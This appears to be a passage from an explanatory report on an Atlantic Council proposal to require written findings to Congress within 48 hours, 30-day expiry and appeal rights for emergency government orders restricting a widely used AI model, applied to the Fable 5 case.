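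The Atlantic Council article proposes firmer rules for emergency orders against widely used models. Officials would have to send the relevant committees of Congress a written finding of broad, ongoing harm within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence, and the company could appeal. In the Fable 5 case, Congress would have seen the evidence by 14 June. The 30-day limit would have made no difference, since the government lifted the controls before then.

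At present these duties depend on officials' goodwill. By its own terms, the June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and a later president could replace it, so binding rules would need an act of Congress. Legislators would also have to avoid punishing candour because, as the Atlantic Council article warns, developers may stop telling CAISI about problems if their disclosures can trigger a restriction.
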